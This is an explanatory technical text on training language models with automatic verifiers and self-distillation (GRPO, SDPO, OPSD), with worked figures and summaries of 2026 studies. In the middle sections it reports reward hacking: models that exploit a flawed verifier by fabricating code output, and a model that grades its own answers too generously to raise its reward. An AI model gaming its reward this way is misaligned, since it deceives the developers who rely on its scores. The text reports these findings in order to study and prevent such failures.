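Human comments are expensive, so only a few drafts get them. When an answer is either right or wrong, a program can mark it instead. Suppose the magazine has an archive of questions about company accounts, such as how much Northgate Foods' revenue rose in 2024, along with the correct answers. A program can compare the model's answers with the stored ones. It can't mark answers to new questions, which have no stored answers yet, so the magazine wants the model to practise on the archive until it can answer new questions on its own.

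A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three automatic kinds. An answer checker compares the final answer with a reference. An execution-based checker runs the answer, for example by testing a program's output on particular inputs (unit tests). A model-based verifier is a language model that judges the answer against a reference. All three can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). What counts as an error also depends on the goal. If the magazine wants valid reasoning as well as the right percentage, accepting a correct figure reached by faulty steps is a false positive.

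### Keeping the accepted answers

The simplest method, expert iteration, uses the verifier as a filter:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem, with its reasoning.
2. The verifier marks them, and the developer discards the rejected ones.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the accepted answers.
4. The successor writes the next round of answers, and the cycle repeats.

A problem that the model never gets right adds nothing to the training data. *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, adds a step for these problems. The prompt reveals the correct answer, the model writes reasoning that leads to it, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the problem and the reasoning, with the hint removed. The correct answer is privileged context in this step, so the outside source must provide more than a verdict.

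STaR can only start if the model already does better than chance. GPT-2, a small early model, could not start even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions cause a different problem. A model that guesses will be right about half the time, and the filter keeps the reasoning that came with those correct guesses.

### Reinforcing the accepted answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also learns from the rejected answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out its most common algorithm, GRPO, in four steps:

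1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 or 0.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation), calculated within the group.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to A.

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. An answer with the rarer verdict in its group therefore has a stronger effect on the update. If the verifier accepts all eight or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

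GRPO trains on the model's current answers, so it is on-policy. But every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model reads the right figures from the accounts, sets up the right formula and makes a mistake in the last line, training makes the correct steps less likely too.

### Distilling corrections from error messages

Many verifiers produce more than a verdict. A failed program may come back with "division by zero" and a line number, which GRPO ignores. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) to make use of this information:

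1. The student writes a group of answers to one problem.
2. The verifier runs them and returns its verdicts and any error messages.
3. For each answer, the self-teacher's prompt contains the problem and some feedback, which can be the error message, a correct answer from the same group, or both.
4. The self-teacher rescores the student's answer token by token, and training moves the student towards it, as in the on-policy loop for the style guide.

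Each token now has its own advantage, log p_T − log p_S, the same score as in the single-token version of that loop. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the student is asked for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n and writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n". With that feedback, the self-teacher gives a negative advantage mainly to the "+ 1", while the advantages of the other tokens stay close to zero.

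| | What it uses | Rejected answers | If every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | Verdicts | Discarded | Learns nothing |
| STaR | Verdicts and correct answers | Replaced by reasoning written with a hint | Learns from the hint |
| GRPO | Verdicts | Less likely, all tokens equally | Learns nothing |
| SDPO | Verdicts, error messages and the model's own correct answers | Corrected token by token | Learns from error messages, if there are any |

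### The generation-verification gap

A filter can only teach the model something if the accepted answers are better than the model's usual ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the generation-verification gap. For a model f that writes the answers and a verifier g,

gap(f, g) = U(f filtered by g) − U(f),

where U is the average score, such as the share of right answers. "Filtered" means that, for each problem, the answers g rejects drop out and the rest keep their relative probabilities. The relative gap divides the improvement by the room that was left for it. If the successor reproduces the filtered answers exactly, it gains the whole gap.

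Suppose the magazine's model is right 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 of the 40 right ones and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, so 75% of the 48 accepted answers are right. The gap between 75% and the original 40% is 35 points, and the relative gap is 35/60, or 58%.

In general, with accuracy a, acceptance rate t for right answers and e for wrong ones, the accuracy after filtering is

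a' = a·t / ( a·t + (1 − a)·e ).

The effect of the next round depends on whether the verifier repeats its mistakes. If the stored answer to a question is wrong, for example, the verifier accepts the same wrong figure every time. If all its errors are of this kind, the successor produces only answers that the verifier has already accepted, and the verifier accepts them all again. The second filter removes nothing, and accuracy stays at 75% however many rounds follow.

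Now suppose the verifier's errors are independent from round to round, as they might be if it chose new test cases at random each time. A wrong answer that passed once then has a 20% chance of passing again. Putting a = 0.75 into the formula gives 0.675 / (0.675 + 0.05), or about 93%, and a third round would give about 98%.

A mixture of the two can be worse than either. Suppose half of the 20% acceptance rate comes from wrong answers that always pass and half from chance, while right answers still fail 10% of the time at random. Accuracy then peaks at about 83% in the second round and falls to about 70% by the tenth, because wrong answers that always pass gradually displace right answers that pass 90% of the time.

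These figures rest on several simplifying assumptions. One is that the verifier's error rates stay fixed, although the wrong answers that survive are likely to be harder to spot. Another is that the successor copies the accepted answers perfectly and does equally well on new problems. A third is that the model has the same 40% chance of solving every problem. If it instead had an 80% chance on half of them and none on the rest, the accepted answers would still be 75% right overall, but the successor would score about 95% on the first half and zero on the second, or 47% on average. The successor can therefore be much less accurate than its training data.

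When a model checks its own answers, its errors tend to repeat. Song, Zhang and colleagues ran several rounds of filtering and fine-tuning on school maths problems with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, each judging its own answers. The gap in accuracy between the answers a model kept and all its answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. Two of the models improved by more than this gap in the first round, but only because fine-tuning taught them the answer format the test required.

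The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, the gap was below 1 point at every model size tested, because a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check its answer against. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model was right only 9% of the time, but filtering its answers raised its accuracy by 17 points. Smaller models gained nothing, even though checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one.

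### How verifier errors affect training

Reinforcement learning also depends on whether errors repeat. Rad and colleagues modelled GRPO with random errors and found that the outcome turns on

J = t − e,

the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and a lower J only makes this slower. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over. The magazine's verifier has J = 0.7, so random errors would delay the model without limiting it. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the verdicts, and training switched from helping to harming at J = 0, as predicted. Their model also implies that GRPO cannot teach an answer whose initial probability is zero, though whether RLVR widens what a model can solve in practice is a separate dispute.

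In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers whose errors follow a pattern. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately built errors into the verifiers. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. The effect was similar when the verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the model learned to avoid that format.

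A verifier that accepted wrong answers in a consistent pattern did lasting damage. When it accepted answers that were close to correct, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and accuracy stopped rising. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and still did most of the arithmetic properly, but it stopped improving. When the word was "python", the model wrote code, made up its output, and ended with almost no right answers. The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur, so a developer has to read the accepted answers during training as well as measure the verifier beforehand.

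Ordinary weak verifiers may be less dangerous than these artificial ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training three model families against real but incomplete test suites. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow in any family and fell in one. Even so, close to half of the undeserved reward in one run went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could have identified in advance.

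### What SDPO achieved in its original tests

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 competition programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a correct answer from the same group of attempts, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

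In the programming runs, students did best when their self-teacher was given both error messages and correct answers. At step 60, they reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with correct answers alone, and 48.3% with both. The untrained model scored 42.5% with both in its prompt, so the student trained with both outperformed it on these problems. However, SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

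The paper discloses in a footnote that the model trained on the same 131 problems used in the programming test. Training used a random half of the final unit tests. A model could therefore score well by remembering how to solve these particular problems.

### The re-test on unseen problems

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (October 2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues split the LiveCodeBench problems into two equal sets, trained on one and tested on the other. They ran each method for 200 steps with four random seeds. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

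| Model | GRPO, unseen problems | SDPO, unseen problems | SDPO, training problems with new unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

SDPO's large gains on the training problems held up on new unit tests, so the model had learned programs that worked. But those gains did not carry over to other problems. SDPO students also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each training problem than GRPO students. This would be expected if the student mostly learned answers to specific problems, because its self-teacher often had a correct program for the problem it was solving. Each set held only about 65 problems, and SDPO might generalise better from thousands. But GRPO used the same problems and still improved on unseen ones.

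The re-test reproduced SDPO's early advantage. At 80 steps, about where the original comparison ended, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems with all three models. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps with the two Qwen models, while SDPO kept its lead with Olmo. The original result seems real, but it measures how quickly a model learns to solve its training problems.

Adhinarta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all five. The last two columns give the average change on the other four subjects.

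| Trained on | Original, same subject | SDPO, same subject | GRPO, same subject | SDPO, other subjects | GRPO, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials | 59.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

On the subject used for training, the two methods performed about the same, averaging 66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO. Training on any of the sciences with SDPO clearly worsened performance on other subjects. Hübotter and colleagues had reported slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, but they trained on programming and used general tests of instruction following, writing and knowledge.

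One possible explanation is that SDPO's updates are consistent but point the wrong way. The re-test compared the direction of each method's first updates with the direction that would raise reward on unseen programming problems, on a scale from 1 (the same) to −1 (the opposite). For Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored 0.12 and SDPO −0.17, and SDPO also scored lower than GRPO with the other two models. The reference direction came from GRPO, which may favour GRPO. The re-test's results also cast doubt on whether OPSD's gains come from its reference solutions.

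Other groups' results mostly agree. Li and colleagues trained models with SDPO on one set of science questions and tested them on harder ones from another. Accuracy on chemistry fell from 40.45% to 28.62% as training went on. *STEPS* (2026) reports that SDPO's validation accuracy declined on long maths problems across more than twelve configurations, while the answers got shorter. Hübotter and colleagues had also seen answers get shorter on science questions, and took it as a sign of efficient reasoning. Li and colleagues' paper and *STEPS* both propose rival methods, so their authors had less reason to find SDPO's best settings.

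Other evidence favours SDPO. The margins reported in *I-SDPO* (2026) imply that SDPO scored about 66% on science questions and GRPO about 57%, though the tests covered only the subjects used in training. *I-SDPO* argues that the self-teacher helps most while every attempt is failing, when GRPO has nothing to learn from, and hinders the student once it starts to succeed. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) applies a similar idea, training on correct attempts with GRPO and on failed ones with SDPO. Both designs are consistent with SDPO's early lead in the re-test.

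Hübotter and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply by 7 October 2026. The re-test covers only two model families and the original recipe, so a later variant might still generalise.

### When error messages add nothing

The value of SDPO's extra information is uncertain. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) used SDPO to adapt a 120-billion-parameter model to five tasks in writing GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. With compiler errors, timings and other execution feedback in the self-teacher's prompt, an average of 26.3% of the model's programs were both correct and faster than a reference version. Without that feedback, the average was 30.4%, and the share was higher in each of three runs.

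Feedback brought no visible benefit, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs (18.8% to 35.6% with feedback), so the experiment is not good evidence that feedback did harm. Barnes suggests that a model this large may already know the information in the error messages. The updates were also very brief and took place at test time, on the tasks being tested, so the result is weak evidence about a full training run.

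### Whether the successor learns to check

A successor that gives better answers isn't necessarily better at checking them. Expert iteration and GRPO use the verifier's verdict to choose or weight answers, but the model never has to produce a verdict itself. In SDPO, the student learns to write as if it had seen the feedback, which may prevent errors without teaching it to recognise them. Adhinarta and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in which even the self-teacher, with privileged information in its prompt, could not reliably tell the student's right answers from its wrong ones, so the student is unlikely to learn that ability from it.

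Some training may make a model worse at checking itself. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that STaR often makes calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, much worse. A plausible reason is that the model trains only on accepted answers, so its training data has no examples of it being wrong.

This weakness is more serious when the model acts as its own verifier. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) tested this on requests with several requirements, such as a length limit and a list of points to cover. The model learned to mark its own answers too generously, which raised its reward without improving the answers, and training needed an explicit correction to prevent a collapse. With a separate learned verifier that worked through a checklist, scores rose by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but the checking still came from outside the model.

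Davidson and colleagues found that models recognise new facts before they can supply them, which is the best evidence that training can teach checking. But those models learned from plain statements, without a verifier, and judged answers the researchers had written. A model may find it harder to judge its own answers, because whatever made it write a wrong answer can also make that answer look right. This could explain why Song, Zhang and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia.

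A developer who wants to know whether checking has improved should give the original and the successor the same fixed set of answers, half of them right, and compare J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. Suppose the original accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, while the successor accepts 90% and 60%. The successor accepts more right answers, but its J is 0.3 compared with the original's 0.5, so it is a worse checker. Letting each model judge its own answers would hide this, because a successor that is right 75% of the time can approve everything it writes and still give the correct verdict 75% of the time.

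## Testing what was absorbed and where the gain came from

Suppose the magazine trains its model to answer questions about company accounts, using a self-teacher that sees a worked solution to each question, and the model's score on new questions rises from 40 to 60. The model may have absorbed methods from the solutions. But practising on this kind of question, learning the answer format or writing out more of its working could also have raised the score, even without the solutions.

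To find out, the magazine trains two more successors, changing only the teacher's input. These scores are also invented.

| What the teacher saw | Score on new questions |
|---|---|
| No training (original) | 40 |
| Nothing extra | 55 |
| The solution to a different question | 54 |
| The right solution | 60 |

Training without any solution accounts for 15 of the 20 points. Adding an unrelated solution lowers the score by 1 point, which is the effect of the extra text. Training with the right solution gives a score 6 points higher than training with the unrelated one, so the magazine can credit only those 6 points to the solution's content.

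### What each control rules out

The run with nothing extra can rule out gains from practice, but only if the teacher and student differ in some other way, such as a different way of answering. If they start as the same model with the same prompt, they agree on every token, so the divergence is zero and training changes nothing. In that case, the control to rely on is the unrelated solution, which should closely resemble the real one. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, took some of their unrelated solutions from the same branch of maths and matched them for length.

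A stricter control is to train with wrong content. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gave the self-teacher only the final answer to each problem, then repeated the training with wrong answers. Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.0% on competition maths before training and 39.9% after training with correct answers. With two sets of wrong answers, it scored 42.2% and 40.8%. OLMo-3-7B-Think started at 63.5% and got worse in every version, ending between 56.9% and 58.9%. Whether the answers were right made no clear difference to either model.

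A model can't solve unseen problems by recalling memorised answers, so re-testing SDPO on such problems showed that its coding gains relied on memorisation. Tests in other domains show which abilities the training has damaged.

Matching compute matters most when comparing different methods, because the same number of training steps can require a hundred times more compute with one method than with another. Li and colleagues trained models with OPSD and GRPO on the same maths problems for 50 steps each. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, OPSD reached 38.0% after 0.66 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), and GRPO reached 37.1% after 114. With the 8-billion-parameter model, both finished below the original's 64.1%, OPSD at 60.8% after 2.2 GPU-hours and GRPO at 63.4% after 280.

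The last three controls guard against gains that come from chance, memorized problems or quirks of one model family. AIME has only thirty problems, so one extra correct answer adds more than 3 points. Robert and Qader cite measurements in which two random seeds for sampling answers gave scores up to 15 points apart, so a single run is weak evidence. They also report that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory but fail on tests published after their training data ends. Using such newer tests rules out memorization. A random training signal can also raise the scores of Qwen models, though not those of Llama or OLMo. Many self-distillation results come from Qwen3, so it is important to test a second model family.

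### The four-stage audit

Qiu and Agarwal applied most of these controls to OPSD and followed the worked solution's influence through four stages. For absorption to occur, the teacher must be able to use the solution (*source*), and the teacher's token probabilities must then carry useful guidance (*encoding*). The student must also learn from those probabilities (*transmission*) and apply what it learned unaided (*expression*).

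In the first stage, Qiu and Agarwal collected hard maths problems for each of three model sizes that the model had failed in all twelve attempts. This left 111, 44 and 35 problems, respectively. The frozen teacher then made four new attempts at each problem. The table gives the percentage of valid solutions.

| What the teacher saw | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 2.93 | 1.14 | 0.00 |
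| An unrelated solution | 1.13 | 1.70 | 1.43 |
| The right solution | 40.54 | 64.20 | 58.57 |

The teacher can clearly use the solution, but it does so partly by copying. Copied steps are poor teaching material because the student won't have the solution. A judge model compared answers without being told which came from a teacher with the solution. It found that a third of the 105 confirmed improvements closely reproduced the solution and only 45.7% justified their own steps. On problems from another collection, 10.0% were close copies and 87.5% justified their own steps, but this sample had only 40 improvements.

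The teacher was also good at recovering from a student's errors. Qiu and Agarwal cut off a student's attempt just after a confirmed error, and the 4-billion-parameter teacher continued from there. It reached a valid solution 88.5% of the time when it was given the correct solution, 66.0% when it was given nothing extra, and 51.0% when it was given an unrelated solution.

The teacher was much worse at noticing the errors. At each model size, the researchers showed it 200 pairs of partial attempts, one sound and one with an error in each pair, and asked whether each attempt was correct so far. Even when given the solution, the teachers flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the wrong attempts. The two smaller models would have been more accurate overall if they had answered "no error" every time. Some replies failed only because the verdict was in an unusable format, but these were at most about a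 fifth of the total. A teacher can apparently rescue an attempt by solving the problem again from the solution, without finding the student's mistake.

That is a problem for the second stage, because in self-distillation the teacher only rescores what the student wrote. Adding the solution increased the divergence between teacher and student in all twelve settings tested. But the divergence was usually no larger on wrong attempts than on right ones, so it did little to show where correction was needed. Qiu and Agarwal also had the student write four short continuations from a point just before an error, then chose among them using either the student's or the teacher's probabilities. Using the teacher's probabilities raised the eventual success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% with the smallest model, but made no reliable difference at the two larger sizes.

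*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Finding a mistake requires comparing the attempt with the solution until the discrepancy turns up, and a model that only rescores the attempt has no room to make that comparison. The paper measures how far the teacher's probabilities shift just after the first confirmed error, relative to the correct parts of the same attempt, and subtracts the effect of an unrelated solution. With Qwen3-1.7B as teacher, the right solution produced shifts between −0.17 and 0.14 standard deviations on three sets of problems. A written critique by GPT-5.2, which had seen the same solution, produced shifts between 0.75 and 0.99.

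The remedy is weaker when the model writes its own critiques. These gave shifts of only 0.16 to 0.25, and about a fifth of them pointed to a spot within five sentences of a real error, compared with 57% to 67% of GPT-5.2's critiques. This agrees with the low flagging rates in the audit. It also suggests that some of the advantage Kara and Ersoy found for step-by-step critiques may depend on having a good critic, which is a second outside source.

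### Training with and without the solution

The third stage contains the most important comparison. As in OPSD, the student used Qwen3's direct mode and the frozen teacher used its reasoning mode. Qiu and Agarwal varied only whether the teacher saw the solution. Each run used the same 3,200 problems and 100 steps, with three seeds. The table gives average accuracy on five competitions held between 2024 and 2026.

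| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, direct mode | 8.67 | 16.08 | 18.35 |
| Successor, teacher saw solutions | 8.51 | 28.66 | 36.07 |
| Successor, teacher saw only problems | 9.87 | 43.87 | 44.67 |
| Original, reasoning mode | 36.26 | 60.42 | 62.52 |

Removing the solution improved the student by 1.36, 15.21 and 8.60 points. The 95% interval for the smallest model runs from −0.33 to 2.93, so there may be no difference at that size. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it runs from 0.90 to 13.30. Intervals based on three seeds are only a rough guide, as Qiu and Agarwal acknowledge.

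The gain probably came from the model's own longer reasoning, which the successor seems to have absorbed. Qiu and Agarwal call this "reasoning arbitrage". As the table's last row shows, letting the 4-billion-parameter original reason at length raises its score by 44.3 points, with no training and no outside source. The successor trained without solutions gained 27.8 points in the direct mode, or 63% of that difference.

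The result depends on when and how the student is tested. After 20 steps, students whose teachers saw solutions were ahead by 1 to 2 points at every model size. By step 100 in the reasoning mode, the choice of teacher changed the two larger models' scores by less than a point, but the smallest model scored 2.59 points higher when its teacher had seen solutions. A single test in the direct mode at the end of training would not have shown the early lead or the reasoning-mode results.

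Training also did little for problems that the original had failed in all sixteen direct attempts. After about sixteen passes through these problems, successors answered only 3.2% to 7.2% of them correctly in the direct mode, compared with 61.7% to 78.2% in the reasoning mode. But the sets held only 60, 24 and 11 problems, so sixteen passes amounted to very few updates.

For the last stage, the researchers trained students directly on verified corrections of their mistakes. The students became better at predicting corrections for problems they hadn't seen, but they did worse than students trained with ordinary OPSD when continuing from an error unaided. When corrections replaced all the usual training, accuracy on the five competitions fell below that of the original model, by 7.25 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.42 at 8 billion. The test used at most 25 new problems, and the original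 models already solved 86% to 92% of them, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

### How the reasoning mode transfers

Adhinarta and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. They kept the student in the direct mode and varied the teacher's mode and input. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy in the direct mode on three competitions. The original model scored 19.3.

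| What the teacher saw | Teacher in reasoning mode | Teacher in direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| An unrelated solution | 33.2 | 19.1 |
| Nothing extra | 44.6 | 20.4 |

The right solution and an unrelated one gave almost identical results, but switching the teacher to the reasoning mode added between 7.6 and 28.9 points across four model sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The scores are inflated because they come from the checkpoints that did best on the test itself, but this is true of every row.

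The students' answers also showed signs of the transfer. With a reasoning teacher, direct answers became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, and up to 69.9% of them contained a marker that closes the reasoning section, although the prompt had already closed it. These students were reasoning at length in a mode meant for short answers. A developer who wants long reasoning can get it without this training by switching on the original model's reasoning mode, which scores 63.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset scored 50.0 in the direct mode, higher than any version of OPSD.

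Olmo-3-7B-Instruct has no such switch, so Adhinarta and colleagues compared two teachers. The model gained 3.6 points when a copy of itself was the teacher and 13.8 when the teacher was Olmo-3-7B-Think, a related model trained to reason at length. This supports the same explanation in a second model family, though Olmo-3-7B-Think was trained separately and may also know more than the student.

Li and colleagues also found the reverse effect. When they paired a student in reasoning mode with a teacher in direct mode, average accuracy across three Qwen3 sizes fell from 53.5% to 36.6%. A test of outside guidance should therefore keep the student and teacher in the same mode or vary their modes separately.

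### Whether the updates point towards higher reward

There is a theoretical reason to expect self-distillation to work. Suppose an ideal teacher takes the student's own probabilities for complete answers, π(y), and multiplies those of all correct answers by the same factor:

π*(y) = π(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z.

Here R(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β sets the strength of the correction, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the student is right 40% of the time and the factor e^(1/β) is 3, the ideal teacher is right (0.4 × 3)/(0.4 × 3 + 0.6), or about 67%, of the time.

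Moving towards this teacher is the same as moving towards higher reward. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. Reducing the divergence from the teacher moves the weights along

−∇KL(π*‖π) = E_π*[ ∇log π(y) ] = (1/Z) · E_π[ e^(R(y)/β) · ∇log π(y) ].

Since R is 0 or 1, e^(R/β) equals 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)·R. The average of ∇log π(y) over the student's own answers is zero, so the 1 drops out and leaves

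((e^(1/β) − 1)/Z) · E_π[ R(y) · ∇log π(y) ].

The expectation is the gradient of the student's average reward, and the factor in front of it is positive. If a real self-teacher resembles the ideal one, its first updates should point in roughly the same direction as those of reinforcement learning.

Adhinarta and colleagues tested this for OPSD with the same −1 to 1 agreement scale they had used for SDPO. They measured agreement with the direction GRPO would take on the competition problems. On the four Qwen3 sizes, all 24 versions of OPSD scored below zero, from −0.205 to −0.067, while GRPO in direct mode, trained on the same problems, scored between 0.018 and 0.166. With Olmo, every method scored slightly above zero, but none clearly so. The solution barely affected the direction. For Qwen3-8B, the six combinations of teacher mode and context all scored between −0.172 and −0.157.

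A small enough step in a direction with negative agreement lowers the reward. Yet versions of OPSD with negative scores raised Qwen3-8B from 19.3 to as much as 44.6 on those same competitions. The effect of the first step is evidently a poor predictor of the result after a hundred or more. Qiu and Agarwal's training curves may explain both results. In the direct mode, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.9 points over the first 20 steps at all three model sizes, with or without solutions, and the two larger models improved sharply only later. A negative score is a reason to watch the early checkpoints, but judging the final result still requires a full run.

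OPSD's and SDPO's updates were nearly identical from seed to seed, while GRPO's varied widely. Low variation makes training look orderly, but it doesn't show that the updates are moving the model in the right direction.

### Where the guidance itself may matter

These audits mostly cover maths, code and logic puzzles, with some science questions and simple tool calls. The trained models had at most 14 billion parameters. None of the audits tested a system prompt or an agent working through a long task.

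Other kinds of guidance probably behave differently, because longer reasoning can make up for missing computation on a maths problem but not for missing information, such as a house style or the name of a company's founder. A successor that gets such information right unaided must have learned it somewhere. With a style guide, the magazine can confirm this by training a second successor on a guide with the opposite rules. If each successor follows its own guide, the content has passed into the weights.

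Gains from general guidance are harder to attribute. A system prompt that asks for caution or politeness may only bring out habits the model already has, so it needs the same controls as a maths solution. Agents, such as those trained on lessons from their own past attempts, need these controls too because they also get a lot of practice, which could explain their gains.

Solutions are sometimes useful even in maths. In Qiu and Agarwal's tests, Purified OPSD, which removes the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone, finished 0.74 to 1.86 points above the original model, while standard OPSD finished 1.92 to 3.57 points below it. Teacher and student both used the reasoning mode, so a change of mode can't explain the gain. With OLMo-3-7B-Think, the purified signal scored 58.5%, the standard signal 52.4% and the original model 55.8%. A purified run with an unrelated solution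 would help show whether the gain came from the solution's content.

Other evidence supports this. When Li and colleagues matched the modes and limited drafts to 256 tokens, using the right solution gave scores 1.6 points higher than using an unrelated one, averaged over five models. At 1,024 tokens the difference disappeared. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. On an exam benchmark, the student scored 63.0 when the teacher was given nothing extra, 59.5 when it was given the final answer and 71.3 when it was given step-by-step hints. The form of the guidance may therefore determine whether a model absorbs its content.

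### A test protocol

1. Write down what the successor should be able to do without the guidance. Set aside unseen problems, some from other domains and some published after the model's training data ends.
2. Score the original with and without the guidance, in every mode and at every length limit you plan to use.
3. Give the teacher the real guidance, an unrelated version and nothing extra. Read a sample of its correct answers and look for copying.
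4. Train a successor under each of these three conditions. Keep the problems, steps, modes and seeds the same. If the guidance is an arbitrary rule, add a run with the opposite rule.
5. Train a rival with an established method, such as GRPO, on the same compute budget.
6. Use at least three seeds, and more if the differences are small. Choose the final step in advance, but save earlier checkpoints.
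7. Test every successor without the guidance. Record accuracy, pass@k and answer length in each mode.
8. Restore the guidance and test again, to see what is still only in the prompt.
9. Repeat the main comparison with a second model family.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Real guidance beats both the unrelated version and nothing extra on unseen problems | The successor absorbed some of the content | Repeat with a second family |
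| All three successors improve equally | Practice or a change of mode | Compare with the original in its longer mode |
| Real and unrelated guidance both beat nothing extra, by the same amount | The extra text changed the teacher's behaviour | Try a short generic instruction |
| Nothing extra beats real guidance | The guidance distorts the teacher's signal | Shorten it, purify the signal or leave it out |
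| The teacher improves with the guidance but the student doesn't | Rescoring doesn't carry the useful part | Give the teacher a written critique |
| The training loss falls but unaided scores don't rise | The student predicts the targets without using them | Stop early and change the targets |
| Scores rise only on the training problems | Memorised answers | Train on more varied problems |
| Scores rise in one domain and fall in others | Narrow specialisation | Mix in other tasks or use GRPO |
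| The gain disappears on recent tests or in another family | Leaked test problems or a quirk of the model | Don't credit the guidance |

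## Deciding when the outside source can be withdrawn

Suppose the magazine's successor gets 200 test items right without the style guide in its prompt. The editors can conclude that its error rate is low, at least on similar items, but not that it will get every item right. For example, the guide may have a rule for election results that the test didn't cover. The successor may have learned that rule, but the editors can't know this from the test when they decide whether to drop the guide.

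A random sample is enough to support the claim about the error rate. Lu studies a kind of rule simple enough to allow a proof, and works out what it takes to know that a successor is right on every input.

### Certifying a yes-or-no rule

In Lu's setting, a teacher applies a fixed rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number. The learner knows what kind of rule it is, but not which one. In the three-bit example, each rule uses a fixed subset of a number's last three binary digits (the ones, twos and fours). The result is 1 if an odd number of the digits in that subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are eight such rules.

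The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the teacher replies 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit:

| Number | Ones | Twos | Fours | Rule using ones and twos | Rule using fours only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The learner gained nothing by asking about 6. Adding the binary digits of 3 and 5 without carrying, so that 1 + 1 gives 0, produces the digits of 6. Under any of the eight rules, the answer for 6 is therefore the sum of the answers for 3 and 5, which the learner already had. If the learner asks about 1 instead, the teacher replies 1, and only the first rule is left. The learner can then answer for every whole number without the teacher.

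In general, each input x has a list of d features, φ(x), each 0 or 1. The rule is an unknown list θ of the same length, and the answer is

f(x) = θ · φ(x) mod 2.

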